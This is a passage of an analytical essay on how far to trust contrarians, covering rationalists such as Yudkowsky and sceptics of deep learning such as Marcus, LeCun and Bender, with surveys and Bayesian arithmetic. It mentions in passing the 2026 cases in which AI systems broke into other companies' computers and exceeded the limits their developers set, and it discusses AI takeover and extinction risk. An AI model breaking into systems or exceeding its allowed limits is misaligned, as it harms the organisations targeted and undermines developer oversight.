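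In 2012 psychologists reported that people who believed one conspiracy theory were more likely to believe another, even when the two contradicted each other. The more people believed that Princess Diana had faked her death, the more they believed that British intelligence had murdered her. But *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?* (Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković, 2019) found no correlation or a negative one among 252 people in Serbia when two theories strictly ruled each other out.

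Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues explained the earlier result in 2023. People who firmly reject both theories rate both low, which can produce a positive correlation even if nobody believes both. In their four studies, on average less than 3% of participants endorsed both theories. Bellingtier (2023), in *Social Psychology*, notes that correlations between theories that don't contradict each other might also come largely from people who believe neither.

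Miani and colleagues then reanalysed eight studies with 8,590 participants, including van Prooijen's. They treated each answer as a probability. If two theories can't both be true, the probabilities a person gives them should add up to no more than 100%. Among people with a strong tendency to believe conspiracy theories, 58% broke this rule at least once, compared with 11% of the rest.

The 3% and the 58% measure different things. On a five-point scale, Miani and colleagues count "unsure" as 50% and the next step up as 75%, so someone who leans towards murder and is unsure about the faked death gives a total of 125%. She has made a mistake, but she doesn't believe that Diana is both dead and alive. Participants also judged several pairs of theories, and a mistake on any one pair was enough to count.

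In another experiment, more relevant to the rationalists' critics, Miani and colleagues asked 469 Americans about invented events, such as a girl disappearing on a skiing trip. Those inclined towards conspiracy theories were more likely to give impossible probabilities for innocent explanations, for example that she had fallen from a cliff and that an avalanche had caught her. So some of the bad reasoning seems to carry over to subjects where people have no view to defend.

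Dissenting views about science are less closely bundled. Lewandowsky, Gignac and Oberauer (2013), in *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science*, surveyed Americans and found that conservative and free-market views strongly predicted rejection of climate science but had weaker and conflicting effects on attitudes to vaccines. People more inclined to believe conspiracy theories were also more likely to reject climate science, vaccines and genetically modified food, but the strength of the link varied widely among the three.

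Other surveys also show that many people dissent on only one subject. In *How to distinguish climate sceptics, antivaxxers, and persistent sceptics*, which covers several countries, 35% of respondents didn't consider climate change a major threat to their country and 17% were sceptical about COVID-19 vaccination. Even if every vaccine sceptic was also a climate sceptic, about half the climate sceptics weren't sceptical about vaccination. *Comparative analysis of Australian climate change and COVID-19 vaccine audience segments* identifies climate sceptics who were enthusiastic about vaccines.

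The reasons for dissent also differ by topic. According to *Psychological Distance to Science as a Predictor of Science Skepticism Across Domains*, people who feel that science is for people unlike themselves tend to distrust genetically modified food, while those who think the effects of science lie far in the future tend to doubt climate change and evolution.

None of these samples closely resembles expert dissenters. Light recruited ordinary Americans online. Duesberg surely would have passed a quiz about insects, so we would learn nothing about him from one. An educated person who rejects expert opinion after reading the technical literature may be right, or may be wrong for quite different reasons. The studies justify some suspicion of a stranger who rejects several scientific findings, but they are weak evidence about the members of LessWrong.

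### The correct contrarian cluster

Yudkowsky expected unorthodox beliefs to go together and tried to make use of that pattern. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), he suggests that some people are willing to hold unpopular views in general, which would explain why someone who thinks explosives destroyed the World Trade Center is also more likely to believe in homeopathy. He adds that he would be wrong if the statistics showed only separate groups of beliefs, with no correlation between the groups.

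He thinks some people hold unpopular views because they have examined the evidence well. To find them, he would ask thousands of educated people about many disputed subjects, including a few questions whose answers he considers certain. He would then see what the people who got those questions right believe about the other subjects. If they were unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, he would reconsider it. Similarly, he would ask a thousand economists about quantum mechanics and see whether those who answered correctly made different economic forecasts from the rest.

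He considers three claims certain enough for this purpose: that there is no God, that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, and that philosophical zombies are impossible. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a quantum measurement happens, each in a different branch of reality. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without conscious experience.

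Two large surveys show how far these views depart from expert opinion. In 2025 *Nature* asked physicists which interpretation of quantum mechanics they preferred, and more than 1,100 replied. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, Bourget and Chalmers questioned about 1,800 philosophers.

| Yudkowsky's answer | Experts | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Many-worlds is correct | Physicists | 15% |
| There is no God | Philosophers | 67% |
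| Zombies are impossible | Philosophers | 53% |

Yudkowsky's views on God and zombies are fairly orthodox among philosophers, although 24% think zombies are possible and most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God. His preference for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is a minority view. The Copenhagen interpretation was the most popular among the physicists surveyed, with 36%. But only about a quarter of them thought their preferred interpretation was correct, and others considered it merely adequate or useful. Yudkowsky differs from them more in his certainty than in his preference for many-worlds.

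His certainty matters because the test works only if the approved answers are right. Suppose careful people are right about 80% of disputed yes-or-no questions, and careless people about 40%. The table shows how many of each would pass a question whose approved answer is "many-worlds", depending on how likely we think many-worlds is to be true.

| Our credence in many-worlds | Careful people who pass | Careless people who pass |
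|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 15% | 29% | 57% |

Someone who is already almost sure that many-worlds is true can use belief in it as a test to find careful people. Someone who is undecided learns nothing from the test, and someone who thinks many-worlds is probably false should trust people less for passing it. The test is therefore circular as a way to check Yudkowsky's own judgment, because using it requires trusting his judgment about physics.

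Yudkowsky knows that a longer list of questions would be more likely to include a wrong answer. One commenter, an academic who said he couldn't follow the mathematics, objected that people like him ought to rely on polls of physicists. Another warned that announcing the right answers would encourage people to pretend to believe them. Many LessWrong readers have by now learned all three answers from Yudkowsky, so their agreement shows mainly that they have read him.

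He also admits that his three questions have more in common with each other than with a subject like nutrition, which he considered one of the most important areas of expert failure. He cited the journalist Gary Taubes, who blames carbohydrates for obesity. Taubes later helped found an organisation to test such ideas, which helped pay for a trial published in 2018. Over a year, the trial's 609 adults lost an average of 5.3 kilograms on a low-fat diet and 6.0 on a low-carbohydrate one, which wasn't a significant difference. Both groups were told to avoid sugar and refined grains, so the trial doesn't show that these are harmless. But it gives little support to the idea that good reasoning about quantum mechanics will lead people to the right diet.

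Yudkowsky also mentioned with approval the contrarian Eric Falkenstein, who writes about finance. A reader later pointed out that Falkenstein has since become a Christian and rejected evolution by natural selection, so he now disagrees with Yudkowsky on two of the questions that Yudkowsky considers settled.

### Lewis and the number of mistaken fields

Lewis argued in 2017 that experts who look at the rationalists' answers in their own subject are usually unimpressed, even when they agree with the conclusion. Though an atheist, he found LessWrong's case against God crude compared with the work of philosophers of religion. He said experts on free will, animal consciousness and quantum mechanics react similarly. He also thought it unlikely from the outset that as many fields were failing as the rationalists believed.

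Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, replied that the errors in these fields have a common cause. In his view, most philosophers haven't absorbed certain ideas from probability theory and computer science, and someone who has can get ahead of them on several related questions at once. Ben uses the same reasoning when he rejects twenty-five damp readings because of one faulty meter, and it is a good answer to the complaint about numbers. Lewis responded that philosophers had tried very similar approaches since the early twentieth century, knew the work of Quine and others well, and had not found it nearly as decisive as the rationalists do.

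Decision theory, the study of how to make rational choices, is the best test because Yudkowsky and his colleagues developed their own theory of it, partly to handle Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a very reliable predictor lets you take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box. In the PhilPapers survey, 31% of philosophers agreed with him and 39% would take both.

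Lewis reported that decision theorists who had seen MIRI's work were lukewarm at best, and some were scathing. When Bensinger asked for examples, Lewis could give only a few remarks about a lack of rigour, so readers have to take much of his report on trust. In 2020 *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected in the field, published a defence of MIRI's theory by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, so specialists considered it worth discussing, though few have adopted it.

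Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked with many in this community, took a position between the two. He thought Yudkowsky had had some striking successes but overestimated how often institutions and fields fail. Shulman thought Yudkowsky had studied many-worlds properly, because physicists state their arguments publicly and Yudkowsky had engaged with those arguments. Shulman had seen no similar effort on nutrition. If he is right, we should judge Yudkowsky's dissent separately on each subject, by asking whether Yudkowsky knows why the experts disagree with him.

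### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's predictions

Ben Garfinkel, whose review of Carlsmith's report put the risk at 0.4%, argued in 2022 that people defer to Yudkowsky too much. His evidence was Yudkowsky's past predictions about technology, a subject much closer to AI risk than quantum mechanics is. Around the age of twenty, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade unless somebody intervened, and he devoted his career to preventing this. In the 2000s he was very confident that AI would improve suddenly, at a time when other people had not yet published many of the arguments against this view. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic and overconfident forecasts, and that his estimates should count for no more than those of other established researchers.

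Garfinkel acknowledged choosing examples that made Yudkowsky look bad. He later conceded that he should have explained how he found them and that he hadn't properly weighed them against Yudkowsky's achievements. Selecting examples this way creates the same problem as listing famous mavericks, since anyone who writes for twenty-five years will make some bad predictions.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people who make no bold claims have no errors to find. He thought a mixed record was to be expected from anyone working on a new subject, and that Yudkowsky's early arguments had since persuaded many capable people. Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different skills. The first person to suggest a theory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may have been first because he needed less evidence than others.

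Garfinkel seems right, and the distinction affects the three versions of the risk claim differently. Ngo's argument is a good reason to listen when Yudkowsky identifies a danger, which supports the claim that the risk isn't negligible. It gives little support to the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain, because that claim depends on the skill for which Yudkowsky's record is weakest.

### The TESCREAL argument

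Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to a much larger bundle of beliefs. In a 2024 article they call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that hope technology will radically improve human beings or carry them into space. Longtermism is the view that improving the very distant future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and ideas, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They think the same beliefs lead companies to build AGI and others to fear it, and that both the effort to build it and the fear of it distract from harm AI is already doing.

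The movements do overlap. Nick Bostrom, for example, helped found a transhumanist association, wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, and inspired many effective altruists. But the movements disagree about a lot, including AGI, which Yudkowsky wants governments to ban and many transhumanists want built as soon as possible. Someone can also accept the case for AI risk while rejecting all seven movements, since none of Carlsmith's premises refers to improving human beings or settling space.

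An idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true. But if many people fear AI because they belong to the same few movements, as this history suggests, we can't count each person's fear as independent evidence of the danger.

### The record on COVID-19 and AI

The community's defenders often cite its early response to COVID-19. In February 2020 several rationalist writers told readers to prepare for a serious pandemic while many journalists were still comparing the disease to flu. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, reported a large profit from betting that share prices would fall. In March, Scott Alexander concluded that masks probably helped, about a week and a half before American health officials recommended them to the public.

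They deserve credit for this, but they were agreeing with some of the experts. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. In mid-February the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said that 40–70% of the world's adults might become infected, and on 25 February a senior American health official warned the public to expect severe disruption. The rationalists did well by listening to worried epidemiologists instead of reassuring politicians, much as Yudkowsky had listened to Sumner instead of the Bank of Japan.

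Some of their later predictions were too gloomy. In December 2020 Zvi Mowshowitz, whose weekly posts on the pandemic were widely read in the community, thought a new variant would probably cause an enormous wave of American infections the following spring. Cases rose somewhat in April but stayed far below their January peak. Nobody seems to have systematically compared the community's forecasts with those of epidemiologists, so the successes may be better known than the failures.

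The community's early attention to AI is the stronger defence of its credibility. Yudkowsky co-founded his institute in 2000 and soon began warning about AI, at a time when hardly any AI researchers discussed it as a threat to humanity. By December 2024, about half of those who answered the AI Impacts survey put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% or more. Even Lewis, who thought the community's record was poor, counted AI as its one big success.

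But experts can come to share a concern that never comes true. The community was right that AI would become powerful enough to deserve serious attention, and the break-ins of 2026 support its warning that systems might exceed the limits their developers set. Its claims about extinction have not yet been tested. In the post on contrarians, Yudkowsky thought the best sign that a dissenter was right was that the experts had ignored their own experimental results for decades, and he admitted that he couldn't claim this about AI.

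### How much should one error count?

Suppose Nora says that the risk from AI is substantial, and you can't assess her reasons. You think there is a 70% chance that she is one of the careful people described above, who are right about 80% of disputed questions, and a 30% chance that she is careless and right about 40% of them. Her chance of being right about AI is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 68%.

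You then learn that she was definitely wrong about nutrition. Careful people make such an error 20% of the time and careless ones 60%, so by Bayes' theorem the chance that she is careful becomes:

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.44

The table shows what happens if you go on to find more errors.

| Known errors | Chance that Nora is careful | Chance that she is right about AI |
|---|---|---|
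| None | 70% | 68% |
| One | 44% | 58% |
| Two | 21% | 48% |
| Three | 8% | 43% |

One error makes a noticeable difference but is no reason to ignore her. If you then found she had been right about another disputed question, the 58% would rise back to 64%.

This assumes that a person who is careless about nutrition is equally careless about AI. If you think there is only an even chance that her level of care carries over, and that her error is otherwise no evidence about her judgment of AI, one error lowers the 68% only to 63%. The surveys of climate and vaccine sceptics suggest that carelessness often doesn't carry over completely. An error about a closely related subject should count for more, which is why Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology damages his credibility on AI more than anything he believes about diet.

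The errors also have to be separate. If Nora was wrong about zombies, free will and decision theory because she applied one mistaken idea to all three, that is closer to one error than to three, and her chance of being right about AI is nearer to 58% than to 43%. They also have to be known errors. Many-worlds may well be true, so believing it doesn't count, though Nora's certainty about it might reasonably worry you.

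### Hinton, Bengio and independent support

Nora's record matters so much because you are taking her word for it, and it would matter much less if she gave reasons you could check. Wegener's mistake about the speed of Greenland was a good reason to distrust his other measurements, but it had no bearing on the fossils, which any geologist could examine. Similarly, someone can read Carlsmith's six premises and look for a false one without knowing what Yudkowsky thinks about physics.

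Few readers can check everything, though. They can find out that AI systems have broken into other companies' computers, but whether a safe system is much harder to build than an unsafe one is a matter of judgment, and on that question they will partly rely on someone's word. They also rely on writers to mention opposing arguments. Someone who has read about the subject only on LessWrong still has some reason to care how reliable the community is.

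The critics' argument is much weaker when people with different backgrounds reach similar conclusions. Hinton and Bengio have publicly warned about extinction, and neither is known for defending many-worlds or cryonics. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he had come to think that digital minds might be superior to biological ones. One reason, which came from his own field, was that thousands of copies of a model can share whatever any one of them learns. Bengio said ChatGPT's abilities had made him rethink how soon AI might match people.

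Hinton and Bengio had probably encountered the community's ideas, at least indirectly. Defenders of Yudkowsky sometimes say that he influenced the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in turn influenced Bengio. The more credit they give him for this, the less they can treat Bengio's agreement as independent confirmation. Still, a person can test an argument independently after hearing it from someone else. Blaser first learned about ulcer bacteria from Marshall, whom he took for a madman, but Blaser's later research was still good evidence. Hinton and Bengio couldn't run a comparable experiment on superintelligence, but they were better able than almost anyone to judge the claims about how neural networks learn.

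The basic worry is also older than the community. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that a machine that could design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

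Hinton and Bengio aren't fully independent of each other either, since they have worked in the same small field for decades. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, their two opinions are worth about as much as 1.3 independent ones. LeCun has worked in that field for decades too and has heard the same arguments, but he thinks the risk is tiny.

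## Sweeping scepticism about deep learning and how its predictions fared

LeCun also thinks that large language models, the neural networks at the core of today's leading AI systems, will never reach human-level intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Other sceptics doubt deep learning as a whole. Their claims can be narrow or sweeping, like claims about AI risk, but are easier to check because many came with predictions.

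In the late 2010s, an opinion piece in Asharq Al-Awsat made the narrow and true complaint that nobody had built a machine that could read as reliably as a sixth grader. The claim that making current systems bigger won't by itself produce general intelligence is also narrow, since something else might. Scientific American's *AI's Big Challenge*, from about 2019, went much further and denied that current technology showed "anything remotely approaching" intelligence. Other sweeping claims are that language models understand nothing, that their progress is an illusion, and that the whole approach is a dead end. According to MIT Technology Review, most AI researchers had already called neural networks a dead end by the 1980s.

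### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural-language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The paper gives the answers of 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those who qualified. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then guessed how many of their colleagues would.

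| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |

In 2022, 83% of researchers doubted that scaling would be enough. Because researchers thought nearly half their colleagues believed it would be, someone who doubted it could easily have felt like a dissenter.

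But a single important problem that scaling couldn't solve would make the first statement false. A researcher who expected scaling to solve nineteen of the twenty most important problems should have disagreed with it, so the 17% figure doesn't show that the field expected progress to stop. In the same survey, 57% thought recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI, and only 30% expected funding and jobs in NLP to fall by half within ten years.

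The field was evenly divided on whether models could understand language, with 51% of survey respondents agreeing that they could, so neither answer was sweeping dissent. That figure may be a little high, because Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, and they were much more likely than Europeans to agree (61% against 31%).

The doubts were only loosely connected, and most people who doubted one thing about language models evidently didn't doubt everything about them. People who thought text-only models could understand language were less likely to think that explicit linguistic structure was necessary, with a correlation of −0.38. But the pattern that best separated enthusiasts for scale from doubters accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in the answers.

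### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report in March 2025 that included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* and Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* turned this into a sweeping claim. A researcher can think scaling is insufficient and still expect today's networks to be a large part of the answer, and the survey suggests that many do. AAAI (2025) reports that 77% of those who answered its questions on reasoning considered it very important to combine learning with reasoning methods.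 About 62% thought at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, but only 25% put the share at three-quarters or more.

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only about 55% chose reasoning. The 62% is therefore about 160 people, a third of the sample, but The Decoder presents it as the view of researchers in general. Researchers who work on symbolic methods also had the most reason to choose that topic.

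Sweeping doubts don't seem to be most researchers' main concern. When O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked respondents what worried them most about AI, in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, about 5% mentioned hype and 4% mentioned poor performance. Researchers also disagree about how far AI will get. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or more, and another quarter put it at around 30% or less.

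So most of the researchers who answered these surveys agree with someone who doubts that scaling is enough, but their answers don't support calling the approach a dead end. The researchers may also be wrong. AAAI's chapter on safety says that five years earlier most of them would have laughed at the idea of guiding an AI system by telling it in English to answer like Gandhi.

### Marcus and the wall

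Gary Marcus, a psychologist, is probably the best-known critic of deep learning. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and that he had anticipated this in 2012. His March 2022 essay was titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Leading systems have nonetheless kept improving at software tasks. METR estimates that the length of task they complete half the time grew from about four minutes, for a model released in March 2023, to about twelve hours in early 2026.

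He says in his defence that he meant particular problems, such as invented facts and unreliable reasoning, which are still with us. That is partly fair, but he gave no date or score that would have shown him to be wrong, so a reader in 2018 couldn't tell whether to expect slower progress or just imperfect systems.

He did better when he was specific. Early in 2024 he predicted that the year would bring seven to ten models at about the level of GPT-4, price wars, no massive advance and no robust fix for invented facts. He was mostly right, though in December OpenAI announced a model, o3, that did far better on tests of reasoning. In 2022 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also made a prediction whose result anyone will be able to check, offering to bet that AI wouldn't manage three of five tasks by the end of 2029. The tasks include working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen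 and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.

### LeCun's table and Bender and Koller's octopus

In an interview with Lex Fridman in January 2022, LeCun described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object will move too, but he thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" was "never gonna learn about this". By the spring of 2023, leading language models could correctly predict what would happen to the object.

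The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a more careful argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with sticks or bears. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text "cannot in principle" learn meaning.

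They also asked GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to complete the words "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text. By the time they presented the paper that July, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which had also learned only by predicting text. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right.

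Their theory can survive this failed prediction because they define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and intentions aren't in the text. On that definition, a model could do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what the numbers mean. As with Duhem's physicist, the failure shows only that the theory or some other assumption was wrong, and here the assumption that arithmetic requires meaning is the easier one to give up. But giving it up leaves the theory making fewer predictions. If no test of what a model can do counts against the claim that it understands nothing, that claim gives us no reason to expect the model to fail.

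Researchers can look inside a model instead. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on written lists of moves in the board game Othello. The network never saw a board, but the researchers could work out the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves usually changed to fit. The network had learned something about what its text described, though a 64-square board is much simpler than the world, and Bender and Koller could reply that a position in a game isn't a speaker's intention.

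### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 and ten take 1,023.

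On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain difficulty both failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models started to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. Marcus saw the results as confirming his argument, which he had made since the 1990s, that neural networks do badly on problems unlike those they learned from.

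Alex Lawsen, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed an AI model as a co-author. He pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so Apple's group had marked models wrong for not solving them. He also argued that the answers to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles were too long for the models to write out, and that models could write a short program to solve the puzzle with fifteen discs. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

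A later study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025), partly supports both sides. Once the researchers removed the impossible river-crossing puzzles, models solved ones with over a hundred pairs of travellers. But the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, which takes only 255 moves, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation.

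The accumulation of small mistakes explains part of the sudden failure on harder puzzles. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of getting any one move wrong. Five discs take 31 moves, so its chance of making no mistake is 0.99³¹, or 73%. That chance falls to 8% with eight discs and about 0.003% with ten. The model's performance seems to collapse although it is equally good at every move. A sudden failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the earlier success was an illusion, though this doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles.

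LeCun used the same arithmetic against language models in 2023. If each word has a chance e of leading the answer astray, the chance that an answer of n words stays correct is:

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each word has a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of staying correct, and a 10,000-word answer has almost none. LeCun thought nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

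His formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. The second assumption is wrong for reasoning models, which often go back and correct mistakes, and usually do better on hard problems when they write more. If errors are independent, they are also easy to reduce at each step. A model that gets 99% of moves right could attempt each move five times and take the majority answer, which would give it about a 99% chance of solving the ten-disc puzzle.

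*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system gave each move to a separate run of a language model and used voting to remove errors. People had divided the task into steps and supplied the method, so the result is better evidence of what engineers can build with language models than of what a model can do alone.

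### Results in 2026

The claim that progress is illusory has fared worst. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take specialists weeks. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch had declared the set too easy to be useful. The rise is too large for the corrections to account for most of it.

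ARC-AGI-3 is harder for the sceptics to dismiss, because they helped to inspire it. François Chollet, who started the ARC series, was one of the people Marcus cited in 2018 as sharing his doubts. The test puts a player into unfamiliar games without instructions, so memorised answers are little use. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the top score among leading models was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July.

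In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two set-ups on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps track of during a game. The extra 37 points came from the software around the model. This is some evidence for the researchers who said scale wouldn't be enough, but not for those who call the approach a dead end.

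Sceptics are right to be suspicious of some scores. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, during training. Like Ben with the damp meter, someone who distrusts that test can disregard its scores, but she would need other evidence to say that the models can't program.

It is less clear whether the AAAI respondents were wrong. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and Marcus denies that it is. Current systems are also more than scaled-up versions of earlier ones, since they write and run programs, search for information and check their work. Marcus argues that adding such tools to a network produces the hybrid of neural and symbolic methods he has long recommended. He deserves some credit for naming the missing part in advance. But the networks write most of these programs themselves,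 which is very different from having experts write down knowledge as rules. And if sceptics count every success that uses a tool as support for their view, they are no longer predicting anything when they doubt "current approaches".

### Where the sceptics still have a point

AI systems are still unreliable on long tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an AI agent may have a roughly constant chance of failing in each hour of a task, which gives LeCun's formula with hours in place of words. If a system has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person 16 hours, Ord's model gives it a 71% chance of finishing an 8-hour task and an 18% chance of finishing a 40-hour one. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than about 14 minutes. LeCun may therefore have been right that errors accumulate but wrong to think the error rate was fixed, since the hourly chance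 of failure roughly halves each time the task length in METR's measure doubles.

Gains in finished work have also been smaller than test scores suggest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. OpenAI's agents needed human help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security.

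These findings support the narrow claim that AI systems are unreliable, but not the claim that AI can do nothing of value, since a 30% rise in releases is large for a new tool. They may also reflect how slowly organisations change, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

LeCun hasn't changed his mind. In September 2026 Alliancy quoted him calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The test results don't refute this, because he thinks such intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world that neither mathematics problems nor simple games measure. But he presented his prediction about the table as a consequence of the same view.

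### Is broad scepticism a composite claim?

For deep learning to be a dead end, every way of extending it must fail. Suppose a sceptic considers five: more data, images and video, training by reward, outside tools, and better memory. If she gives each an 80% chance of failing and treats them as independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one flaw would make all of them fail, the chance can be as high as 80%. She therefore needs a common cause of failure, as a critic of social psychology did.

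The leading sceptics give different reasons for their doubts. Bender and Koller think text lacks any connection to the world. That objection doesn't rule out a model that also learns from images or by acting, and 67% of the NLP researchers surveyed thought such a model could understand language. Marcus thinks neural networks need symbols. LeCun blames the method of predicting one word after another, and wants to replace it with a different kind of neural network that learns how the world works, largely from video. He therefore rejects one method within deep learning rather than deep learning itself, though companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on that method.

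LeCun and Marcus agree that language models will fall short, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems for any one explanation of why. If LeCun's alternative succeeded without symbols, it would refute Marcus, and if a hybrid of language models and symbols succeeded, it would count against LeCun. Similarly, several of Carlsmith's reviewers reached low estimates by rejecting different premises.

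LeCun's theory differs from Bender and Koller's, but their failed predictions rest on the same mistake. LeCun pointed out that no text states what happens to an object on a moving table, and Bender and Koller that text doesn't show what numbers refer to. They all inferred that a model couldn't learn from text what the text didn't state or show directly. But a model that has to predict millions of stories and instructions does better if it picks up the regularities behind them. Marcus made a different mistake when he took the persistent faults of current systems as a sign that progress was about to slow. Many superforecasters, who relied on neither argument, also underestimated AI. If we judge the sceptics by their failed predictions, we should count perhaps two errors rather than three.

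### From capabilities to existential risk

A sceptic who was wrong about AI capabilities should revise his estimate of existential risk only as far as it depended on those mistakes. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects dozens of arguments against worrying about AI. Some depend on advanced AI being far away, such as the comparison with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Others don't, such as the argument that AI systems will fail in small ways first and people will learn from those failures. The paper is partisan, since it was written to rebut these arguments and Yampolskiy is nearly certain of catastrophe, but it shows that a critic who was wrong about timing may still have several other arguments against the risk.

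Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, David Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer, both put the overall risk at 2%, but only Wallace did so mainly because he doubted that capable AI would arrive by 2070. His other probabilities multiply to about 17%, so someone who accepts them but raises his 10% for capable AI to 80% should put the risk at about 14%. The anonymous reviewer had already given capable AI a 90% chance, so evidence that AI is improving quickly can barely change that reviewer's estimate of the overall risk.

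LeCun at first seems more like the anonymous reviewer. He expects AI to match people eventually, and his argument analysed by Koçak and colleagues assumes that AI will be powerful, because the assistants protecting people from manipulation must be at least as smart as the systems attempting it. He adds that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. GPT-3's success at arithmetic is irrelevant to both claims.

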